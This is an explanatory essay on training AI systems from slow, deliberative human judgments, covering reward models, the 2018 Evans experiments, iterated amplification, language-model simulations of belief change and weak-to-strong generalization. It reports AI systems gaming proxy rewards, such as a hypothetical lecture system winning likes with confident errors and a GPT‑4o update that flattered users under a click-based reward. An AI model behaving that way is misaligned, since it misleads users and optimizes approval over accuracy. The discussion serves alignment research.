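# Predicting human deliberation or building it out of smaller judgments

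## Judgments that are too expensive to collect

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their models partly on human judgments. People compare or grade a model's outputs, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Most of these judgments take a few seconds each. Some questions take much longer, because a person may have to read, calculate, run an experiment or talk to an expert before giving a useful answer, and no company can buy millions of such answers. Researchers have proposed two ways around this problem. One is to train a model to predict the conclusion a person would reach after long deliberation. The other is to build the conclusion from many short pieces of work by people and models, and then train a model on the result.

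### How a model learns from ratings

A training label is the answer that someone attaches to an example so that a model can learn from it. For a program that sorts photographs, the example is a photograph and the label is "cat" or "dog". The program guesses, and an algorithm measures how far the guess is from the label, then adjusts the program's internal numbers a little so that its next guess on a similar photograph is closer. Nobody writes rules for recognising a cat, so the program's behaviour depends on the labels, and it will mistake foxes for dogs if the labellers regularly do.

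A chatbot's answer can rarely be checked against a single right one, so people usually compare answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Then they train the language model to write answers that score highly. In this last step the reward model replaces the human judges, and it can score any number of answers that no person has seen.

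Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance that a rater picks A, and a gap of 3 in A's favour gives about 95 per cent. Developers use the formula in reverse to infer the gap from raters' choices. If raters pick A 57 per cent of the time, the inferred gap is about 0.3, which means A is barely better.

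Each choice is usually quick. For the early and influential experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and asked them to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The average comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes longer, but the buyer still has a strong reason to keep each judgment short. Lambert puts a small contract for such data at around $500,000, and thinks that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never gets used in a finished model.

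### Fast judgments, slow judgments and considered verdicts

We want a jury's verdict after it has heard the evidence and a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, even though a guess made at the start would sometimes be right. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford remarks in a summary of its work on the subject that a judge, likewise, should not settle a case by snap decision.

Both examples come from *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which calls a judgment fast if it takes about 30 seconds or less and most people find it easy. The cut-off need not be so sharp. A *fast judgment* is what a person says about a question after seconds or a few minutes, and a *slow judgment* is what the same person says after long thought, research or discussion. This division is based on time and the use of outside information,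 so it is not quite the psychologists' division between intuitive and analytical thinking. Quick mental arithmetic, for example, is analytical but still fast.

Their most useful example is a video lecture that a student finds on YouTube, where clicks and likes help decide what viewers see. Most people click or like on a first impression, but the student would rather rely on the opinion of another student who has tracked down the lecturer's sources and checked the facts. That opinion will often match the first impression, for instance when the lecture is inaudible or off topic, but the two differ when the lecture is pleasant, clear and full of errors.

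Usually nobody does the checking, but it still helps to have a name for the conclusion it would have led to. A *considered verdict* is what a named person or group would conclude after a specified deliberation, whether or not that deliberation takes place. Both must be specified because two careful students may disagree about the same lecture, and one student may think one thing after an afternoon with the sources and another after a month in the archives.

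In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, Evans expresses this in symbols. He writes h*(x) for the judgment that a person called Alice makes about a statement x after long deliberation and research (five days, say), and h(x; t) for her guess after time t. His main example is Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that, as governor of Massachusetts, he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but had cut it. The table shows the probability that Alice assigns to this claim and three others after different amounts of time.

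| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | After long deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative, not real measurements. On Romney, Alice starts out unsure, moves towards disbelief, shifts back a little at nine minutes and ends up certain that the claim is false. On Sharia law, she needs only 20 seconds to reach her final judgment. On the Keynesian response (government spending in a slump), her answer after nine minutes still doesn't indicate her final judgment. Three of the four rows begin at 50 per cent, so nobody could predict from her first answer alone which of these paths she would follow.

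Evans then adds a second person, Bob, who puts the Romney claim at 55 per cent, moves to 70 and stays there. Bob's answers may help predict Alice's final view, which remains the target. Evans gives two reasons for predicting what Alice would think rather than whether the claim is true. First, the slow judgments that ultimately matter most depend on preferences, where there may be no true or false answer to predict. Second, even for political claims, the available labels are the judgments of experts, some of whom are wrong.

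### Why cheap signals work at first

A developer could instead train on signals that are easy to collect. Evans includes quick human judgments, advertising revenue and stock prices among these. He expects that optimizing for them might at first do well by the standard of slow judgment, but that the signals and slow judgment will ultimately diverge.

The lecture example shows why. Suppose a system learns to produce lectures that get as many likes as possible. It starts by fixing the sound and sticking to the subject, and a careful checker would approve of both changes. Once every lecture is audible and on topic, the system has to find other ways to get likes. Getting the facts right adds few, because a viewer would need hours to tell. A confident tone or a good anecdote, true or not, adds more. The system can now gain likes by doing things that the checker would mark down. Likes went with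 quality across ordinary lectures, but they are a less reliable sign of quality in lectures optimized this far for likes.

Lambert says the reward signal in this kind of training is at best a proxy for the real objective, and warns against over-optimizing it. He also reports that raters have known biases and can prefer longer answers, answers that flatter the user's opinions, and answers that merely open well.

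Would more ratings help? Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to doubt it. Raters may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is costly to notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden, and models both with one formula for the log-odds of a choice:

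log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after taking in everything relevant, β is how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is whatever sways the rater regardless of it, such as a liking for a familiar format. If η is zero, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are βΔ. When Δ is 0.3 and β is 1, the log-odds are 0.3 and raters choose the better answer 57 per cent of the time. When Δ is 3 and β is 0.1, the difference in value is ten times as large, but raters still choose the better answer 57 per cent of the time. Collecting a million more votes would make that percentage more precise but wouldn't show which case produced it.

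Even finding out which answer is better can take many votes. The number needed is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), so for a given difference in value, cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the number of votes by a hundred. If η is not zero, the majority can also be wrong. With a pull of 0.5 towards the worse answer, the log-odds in both examples drop to −0.2, so most raters choose the worse answer, and collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain.

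Xing assumes this formula, motivating it with an economic theory of costly attention but not deriving it from that theory. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, offer some indirect support. Uneven attention should produce circular patterns in these votes that no single set of scores can reproduce, and Xing finds more of them than sampling noise would produce. However, people whose preferences are actually circular would produce the same patterns, so the finding is consistent with the account but does not establish it.

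In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers, whose job was to spend significant time with each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response and began to withdraw it three days later. Its early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the clicks contributed. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company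 said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Two obstacles and two routes

Even if fast judgments mislead in the end, Evans names two obstacles to training on slow ones instead. The data are missing, and the reasoning is hard for a machine to reproduce.

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, supposes that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. In that time, a person could make 4,500 fast judgments at four seconds per comparison. A million slow judgments would take five million hours, or a year's full-time work from about 2,500 people.

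The second obstacle is that slow judgments can involve mathematics, scientific experiments and moral deliberation, which may make predicting them AI-complete. Computer scientists use that term for problems that would take something like general human intelligence to solve. The obstacle looked larger in 2018, when Evans and colleagues cited a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Andrew Ng that AI can probably automate whatever takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Language models have since gone far beyond that. Lambert reports that they now write better training answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems, and that developers use models to judge other models' work. The first obstacle remains because, although a model's rating costs very little, checking whether it agrees with what a careful person would conclude still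 requires some careful human conclusions.

Evans also wants training on slow judgments to be commercially competitive with training on signals that are easy to collect. The resulting system should run about as fast, need a training set of similar size, and not take, say, twenty times longer to train. Otherwise, the method may go unused even if it is sound.

*Prediction* means training a model to output the considered verdict directly, without carrying out the deliberation. Developers collect a few slow judgments and many fast ones, so most rows of the table above would have a blank last column. The model learns to fill in the blank from the statement, Alice's early guesses and what people like Bob said. Ought also wants the predictions to be well calibrated, so that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right and it can ask for help when its confidence is low. Evans and colleagues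 collected a dataset to try this out.

*Construction* means producing the considered verdict by answering subquestions and combining the answers. For Romney's claim, one person might look up the state's budget before and after his term while another counts its employees. A third person then sees only their short answers and decides whether "cut" is a fair description. Nobody spends five days on the whole question, and models can take over some of the parts. Developers can then train a model to give the combined answer in one step, and use that model as a helper on harder questions. Repeating this is called iterated amplification.

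### Verdicts that no budget could buy

Alice's five days are expensive, but someone could pay for them. Nobody could pay for a million such verdicts, but a test needs far fewer than training does. Two hundred judgments at five hours each would take a thousand hours, about half a year's work for one person. A developer could collect those two hundred, keep them away from the model, ask it for its own answers, and count how often the two match.

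No one can collect the verdict Alice would reach after a century of reflection. Such verdicts come up when people try to say what a powerful AI system should aim for. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, points out how much reflection would be needed if a good future were defined as one that a person would like "upon reflection". The future may span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To evaluate it, the person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become radically wiser.

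Christiano contrasts this with judging a single action. Suppose an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To train the system to choose well, the person judging it only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence the system has and the time it has to think. People can carry out reflection on that scale, and for training they must, since the labels come from reflection that someone has actually done. In practice, he says, this means relatively short deliberations, such as a week, in which people work with existing AI systems. The Arbital essay leaves open whether they would be well enough informed after a week.

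Even if AI assistants help Alice get through a year's research in a week, that week is a different deliberation from a year alone. The two might lead to different verdicts, and the way to find out would be to carry out both and compare them. No such comparison is possible for a century of deliberation. The most anyone can do is test a method on verdicts that can be collected, then argue that its success carries over to those that can't. That argument is hard to make when Alice could stay at 50 per cent through nine minutes of thought and finish at 20. Verdicts that agreed after a day, a week and a month would be better evidence, but we would still have to assume that the agreement continued for more than ninety-nine years, and philosophers dispute whether reflection on questions of value has a single end point.

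## Learning to predict slow judgments from fast ones

In 2018 Evans and colleagues built two real tables like Alice's, covering hundreds of people, and tested how well various programs could fill in the last column. They chose questions that people can answer in minutes, because they needed real slow answers to check the programs against. The best programs did somewhat better than guessing 50 per cent every time, and the researchers blamed much of the modest result on their own dataset. The results are still worth examining closely, because a program can predict a slow judgment well even when the judgment itself is poor.

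### A table with missing entries

They write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives to question q at time t. It runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for the slow one. The program's guess is ĥ(q, u, t). If T is the set of person-and-question pairs that the researchers keep back for the test, the program's error is

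(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]², summed over the pairs (q, u) in T.

The program's error is the squared difference between its guess and the person's slow answer, averaged over the test. If Alice's slow answer is 0.9 and the program guessed 0.7, the error is 0.04. If it guessed 0.1, the error is 0.64, which is sixteen times as large. Fast and medium judgments may help the program learn, but predicting them doesn't improve its score.

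The truth appears nowhere in this formula. If Alice ends up 90 per cent sure of something false, the right prediction is 0.9.

Companies that recommend films face a similar problem. Their ratings form a table with a row for every film and a column for every viewer, and almost all of it is blank because nobody has seen more than a small fraction of the films. Two viewers who gave the same ratings to twenty films will probably agree about the twenty-first, so a program can use one viewer's rating to fill in the other's blank. This is called collaborative filtering. A common version, matrix factorization, gives each film and each viewer a short list of numbers. One number might end up measuring how funny a film is, and the matching number how much a viewer likes comedy. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds up the results. It works out both lists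 from the existing ratings, so nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean.

Slow judgments add time as a third dimension. In his workshop talk, Evans drew the data as a stack of such tables, one for each time limit. The stack runs from the fastest judgments at the top, where the table has the most entries, to the slowest at the bottom, where it has the fewest. The hope is that the tables are similar enough for a program to fill in the bottom one from those above.

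The comparison with films is weaker in one respect, because the method depends on lasting differences in people's tastes, whereas people checking a fact are all trying to reach the same answer. They may still differ in what they know. Evans and colleagues expected some participants to do better on science and others on sport, and a program could use such differences much as it uses a person's taste for comedy.

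### Fermi questions and political claims

The first task used Fermi estimation, or rough calculation. Participants had to say how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, 60 more for a medium one and 180 more for a slow one. One example asked whether the population of Moscow times the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45 is less than 15 million. Someone with 15 seconds might guess 50 per cent. With another minute, they might notice that Moscow has more than ten million people, so any angle above a degree and a half makes the product too big.

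The second task used statements by American politicians and journalists, such as Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package. Its time limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and participants could search the web. The official answers came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization.

The "slow" judgments therefore took at most about four minutes in one task and eight in the other, far less than the five hours Ought had in mind for a thorough check. Participants could also stop early, so some took less than 30 seconds.

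For the pilot, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, but struggled to design a payment scheme that would stop workers from answering 50 per cent to everything or looking up the Fermi answers. For the main experiment, they used volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

For the Fermi questions, 619 volunteers made 18,577 judgments on 2,379 questions. For the political statements, 594 volunteers made 7,974 judgments on 1,769 statements. Only a third of the judgments were slow, so there were about 2.6 slow judgments per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement. The median participant answered five questions. A full Fermi table of 619 people by 2,379 questions would have almost one and a half million entries, and the volunteers gave slow answers for about 0.4 per cent of them.

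Everyone who gave a fast judgment in this dataset also gave a slow one. A developer on a budget would have far fewer slow judgments, so the researchers simulated this by hiding most of them from the programs. "Light" masking hid 90 per cent of the slow judgments, and "heavy" masking hid 97 per cent. On Fermi, heavy masking left fewer than 190 to learn from.

According to a footnote, for each test answer they always removed the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and they removed the fast judgment four times out of five. So the program usually had no earlier judgment from that person on that question, and had to rely on what other people said about it and on how that person answered other questions. The experiment therefore mostly tested something harder than the original idea, which was to use Alice's first guess to predict her final one.

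### What the programs achieved

Two of the programs used standard collaborative filtering methods: nearest neighbours, which looks for the people whose answers are most alike, and matrix factorization. Both treated the same person at 15 seconds and at four minutes as two different people. Two more programs used neural networks to learn a description of each person and each question, and one of these allowed judgments to change only in a straight line over time. The last real competitor, a pooled regression, fitted a line to everyone's answers to a question over time. It used no information about who was answering or what the question was about.

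The researchers added three baselines. The first always predicts 50 per cent. The second uses the correct answer and predicts that everyone will give it with complete confidence. The third also uses the correct answer, but predicts the average response to true statements if the statement is true, or to false statements if it is false. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 90% hidden | Fermi, 97% hidden | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 90% hidden | Politifact, 97% hidden |
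|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, straight line | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
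| Truth, full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On Fermi questions, the pooled regression had an error of 0.098, against 0.138 for a baseline that always guesses 50 per cent, a reduction of 29 per cent. With 97 per cent of the slow labels hidden, its error rose to 0.114, still 17 per cent below the baseline, so it kept about three-fifths of its advantage. This is the most encouraging result in the table for replacing slow judgments with fast ones. On political statements, hiding the same share of labels shrank the reduction in error from 10 per cent to 7.

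Even the lowest of these errors, 0.098, is large. Its square root is about 0.31, so a typical prediction was off by about 31 percentage points.

The simplest program also performed best. The researchers had expected the neural networks to do well because they could learn about people and questions while keeping the order of the judgments. On Fermi, the networks barely beat 50 per cent, and one fell below that level when labels were missing. The useful information seems to have been in how other people answered the same question, and a linear model was enough to extract it.

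### Why the truth is a poor prediction

A program that knows every answer did much worse than one that shrugs. On Fermi its error was 0.216, against 0.138 for saying 50 per cent. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a person ends up giving probability p to the correct answer. Predicting the truth with full confidence costs (1 − p)², and predicting 50 per cent costs (p − 0.5)². Subtract the second from the first and the squares cancel:

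(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p

So stating the truth is the better prediction only for people who end up more than 75 per cent confident in the right answer. The same formula holds for averages, so we can use the table to calculate the average probability that people gave to the right answer. On Fermi, the gap is 0.216 − 0.138 = 0.078 and the average is 0.75 − 0.078, or about 67 per cent. On political statements, the gap is 0.105 and the average is about 65 per cent.

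The figure of 0.216 also measures the participants' own error, because the squared distance between the truth and a person's answer is the same in both directions. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.25. Participants judging political statements scored 0.242 after up to eight minutes with a search engine, so a program that predicted their answers perfectly would have been almost useless as a fact-checker.

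The third yardstick uses the true answers but allows for people only partly recognizing them. On political statements it had the lowest error in the table, 0.112, so the researchers suggested that a language model good enough to work out the facts could improve the predictions. They had tried the language models of the time and found them hard to train on so few questions. On Fermi, however, the pooled regression had a lower error than this yardstick when given all the slow labels, 0.098 compared with 0.111. Other people's answers can provide information that the true answer doesn't, such as whether a question is misleading. The dataset included some misleading questions, which most people got wrong with some confidence.

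### More time and more confidence

The pilot on Mechanical Turk shows that slower judgments can improve on one measure and worsen on another. About 250 people in each task answered questions from a pool of 500, giving four answers to each question under increasingly long time limits. The share of correct answers rose from 59 per cent for the quickest judgments to 79 per cent for the slowest in the Fermi task, and from 56 to 65 per cent for political statements. Evans and his collaborators also measured squared error against the truth, which tended to fall with more time in the Fermi task but rise for political statements.

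This is because participants also became more confident. In the Fermi pilot, most quick answers were 50 per cent and most slow ones were 0 or 100. If someone went from answering 50 per cent to every question to answering every question with complete certainty, their error would go from 0.25 to the share of their answers that were wrong. It would fall to 0.21 for someone who was right 79 per cent of the time, but rise to 0.35 for someone who was right 65 per cent of the time. Real participants were less extreme, but their errors moved in the same directions.

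This is a problem for prediction because the target is whatever the person ends up thinking, so a model that accurately predicted these slow judgments would reproduce their overconfidence. A strong model trained on flawed judgments might do better than the people who made them, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. But this experiment scored predictions by squared error against their slow judgments, so that improvement would have counted as a mistake.

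The extra minutes mostly made people surer, and people changed sides less often than one might expect. On political statements, their answers crossed 50 per cent in 12 per cent of cases in the second period, 11 per cent in the third and 5 per cent in the fourth. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

Evans also asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between quick and slower judgments. He compared two datasets with the same total cost, one with almost ten quick judgments for every slower one and the other with about 2.3. The quick judgments were informative, but he concluded that spending more of the budget on time to research and calculate helped the programs.

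### What was wrong with the data

Evans and colleagues wrote that their fast and slow judgments were too similar for a program to learn much about the difference. They recommend a task that requires people to do more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, since people stop working when they can't see any progress.

They also couldn't tell most of the participants apart by skill. They ranked people by how well they did on half of their answers and then compared them on the other half, where the top two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. If so, collaborative filtering has no differences in skill to use among them. The answers also carried little information, since people usually gave a true statement a probability between 60 and 100 per cent. A written review or a score on a longer scale would reveal more about the person, but would also be harder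 to predict.

Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was not enough for a program to learn from the wording which ones people find hard. The researchers thought millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, might be enough. They also suggested recording the steps people take while they deliberate.

The most important limit on the results is that the researchers drew the test set at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and test. When a program predicted Alice's slow judgment of the Moscow question, its training data might already have included judgments of that question by Bob and three others. Nobody tested the programs on questions that no one had judged. A developer needs predictions for such questions, because a model in training constantly produces new answers and no human has seen most of them. These are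 also the questions on which Ought most wanted to know whether a program's confidence would match its accuracy. The pooled regression could not make predictions for them at all, since it only combined other people's answers.

### Asking a language model

A language model can try to predict slow judgments about a question that nobody has judged, because it can read the question and bring a great deal of knowledge to it, which the programs of 2018 could not do. Several groups in 2026 tested whether such models can predict how people's views change after they read something or talk to others. They mostly described a person to an existing model and asked it to answer as that person would before and after the reading or conversation. None of them trained a model on slow judgments, so they tested what models can do without the kind of data that Evans and colleagues wanted to collect.

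The political statements in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the Politifact task. In an earlier study, people rated how much they believed a true or false statement on a five-point scale, saw other people's ratings, and could then change their own. The researchers gave 12 models details about 341 of these people, such as age, education and personality scores, and had the models go through the same steps, which produced 1,023 cases to compare. The correlation between the models' first ratings and those of the people they were imitating was 0.31 at best, and the models' later changes to those ratings matched even less well. Eleven of the 12 models followed the crowd more than people did. Among people, the correlation between how far someone was from the others' average and how far they then moved was about 0.32, compared with an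 average of 0.47 for the six models that answer without a separate reasoning step.

Unlike Alice's table, these models had to guess the person's first rating as well as the change. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models then tried to predict each person's second answer. When the researchers supplied the person's real first answer, five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the first answer themselves, all six made systematic errors. Removing the person's age, education and personality from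 the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers tested.

This is decent support for the basic idea of 2018, since a quick answer from the person was more useful than a whole profile. It is weaker support for the claim that models capture what happens after that first answer. People in this experiment left their view unchanged far more often than the models did, so a program that repeated the first answer might also have done well, and an average error of 0.64 doesn't tell us whether the model beat it. The models' rankings of which comments a person had found convincing also had almost no correlation with the person's own. And the questions were matters of opinion, so three comments could change someone's view without settling the question.

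Deliberative polls give people longer to deliberate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) says they aim to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, so the poll taken after deliberation is effectively a considered verdict. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent were for resuming at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the materials and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session.

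Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents and had them read summaries and debate in groups of six. With all six models, the simulated citizens ended with a majority against resuming. The closest model finished at 49.1 per cent in favour, ten points off the real result. Predicting no change from the first poll would have missed by 2.2 points. Telling the simulated citizens how their real counterparts had first answered brought the result closer, but mostly because they then took the side they were told to take. The simulation also lacked the experts and moderators who were present at the real session.

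A total can stay stable even when individual views change a lot, though. In the three large deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), participants' positions changed relative to one another instead of all shifting together. Predicting "no change" may therefore work very well for a panel as a whole but badly for an individual member like Alice.

Models can also get the size or direction of a shift wrong. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found this with data from America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 American voters. Only nine of their 72 questions were factual, and their clearest results are about hostility toward supporters of the other party. After the event, people's hostility had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With the briefing materials alone, GPT‑5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50 points, while three other models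 overshot the human change by a factor of five to seven. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points among the simulated voters of both GPT‑5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That drop was more than three times the human change, and the briefings' arguments didn't cause it.

Unlike the questions behind the evidence so far, the Wason task has a provable answer. It is a logic puzzle in which four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. If the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong at first. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed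 this puzzle online and replaced each person with a copy of a DeepSeek model that started from that person's own first answer. This method simulates the discussion instead of predicting its result in one step, but the aim is the same.

In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51 per cent ended with everyone agreeing. The simulated groups agreed 85 per cent of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 96 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Across all 100 groups, the humans agreed on the right cards 11 per cent of the time and the reasoning agents 84 per cent. The human figure is low partly because silent members' old answers counted against agreement. The reasoning agents had started from the humans' mistaken answers but kept them in only 17 per cent of cases. Most of this agreement had little to do with discussion, since groups of reasoning agents who could not see each other's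 messages still reached identical answers 91 per cent of the time.

The truth-telling baseline of 2018 failed in the same way, because it answered the question instead of predicting what a person would answer. Better knowledge doesn't fix this and may make it worse, unless the model also learns how far people fall short of the right answer. A developer also can't rely on such a model to be right when its answers differ from those of the people it imitates. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same, the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, but 74 per cent of the groups agreed on the wrong cards.

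## What prediction has to assume

Suppose a developer has collected a few thousand slow verdicts, trained a model to predict them, and now wants to rely on its predictions about questions that nobody has deliberated on. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The slow verdicts in the training sample are themselves sound.
2. What the model learned from them carries over to questions for which no slow verdict exists.
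3. The model has learned to predict the verdict, and not something else that agrees with it on the sample.
4. Its predictions stay accurate when a system searches for answers that they rate highly.
5. Its confidence drops where its predictions become unreliable.

Some uses need fewer of these assumptions. Someone who only wants to know what Alice would conclude, right or wrong, can drop the first. Ranking a dozen existing lectures hardly depends on the fourth, since nobody made them to score well with the model. But a company that trains a chatbot on predicted verdicts needs all five to hold on the same questions.

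### Sound verdicts in the sample

A model trained on slow verdicts will tend to reproduce their flaws, such as the overconfidence of the 2018 volunteers. Those volunteers would surely do better with five days than they did with eight minutes, but haste isn't the only cause of error. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) mention a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine or mislabels a disease rarely seen in practice. More time with the scan may make the radiologist more confident without correcting the error.

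Such errors may cancel out. When errors are random, a model trained on many verdicts does pick up what the verdicts have in common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In a second version, added noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The smaller models still improved with more data along the same kind of curve, though the fit was a little looser.

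That noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, however, so a reversal was most likely where the two answers were almost equally good and a mistake mattered little. But with Xing's hidden differences, many judges may miss the same large advantage, and training on more verdicts only reinforces the mistake in the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that errors that depend on the example are much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly over the data.

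A developer can check for some of this by giving a second group a month to answer fifty of the questions that the first group settled in five days. If the second group overturns ten of the fifty verdicts, the training sample is unreliable. If it overturns none, the verdicts are at least stable, but the test would not detect a blind spot that both groups share. The first premise is therefore easier to accept for some questions than for others. It is fairly safe when Alice has to decide whether a lecturer's sources support a claim, because we know roughly what a thorough check involves and can tell when she has skipped part of it.

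### Students that outperform their supervisors

The second premise requires a model to go beyond its labels, possibly in two ways. The labels may be worse than the answers we want, for example when they are quick guesses rather than considered verdicts. Or they may be good but cover only the easier questions, because nobody can collect verdicts on the hardest ones.

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied the case of poor labels. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available, so they put a small model in the place of the people. They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on the correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making mistakes along the way, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the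 large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect labels. They called this the ceiling, and measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90, the share is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or one half. A share of 1 means flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. Any share above 0 is weak-to-strong generalization. EleutherAI, a group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a share of 0.

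The models all belonged to the GPT‑4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task.

| Task | What the student had to do | Share recovered with simple training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Pick one of two answers on matters such as ethics, common sense or sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
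| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which reply a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Two explanations of why a student can do better than the labels it learned from both depend on the student not copying them exactly. Burns and colleagues think that a large model has already learned most of what these tasks require from its original training text, so the labels only need to indicate which ability to use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account in which the student's expected advantage depends on how far its answers differ from the supervisor's.

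Reward modelling is the task most like predicting a human verdict, and it had the worst result. One remedy was an extra term in training that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points on that data. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the share to between 30 and 40 per cent, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, so a developer without those answers could not do the same.

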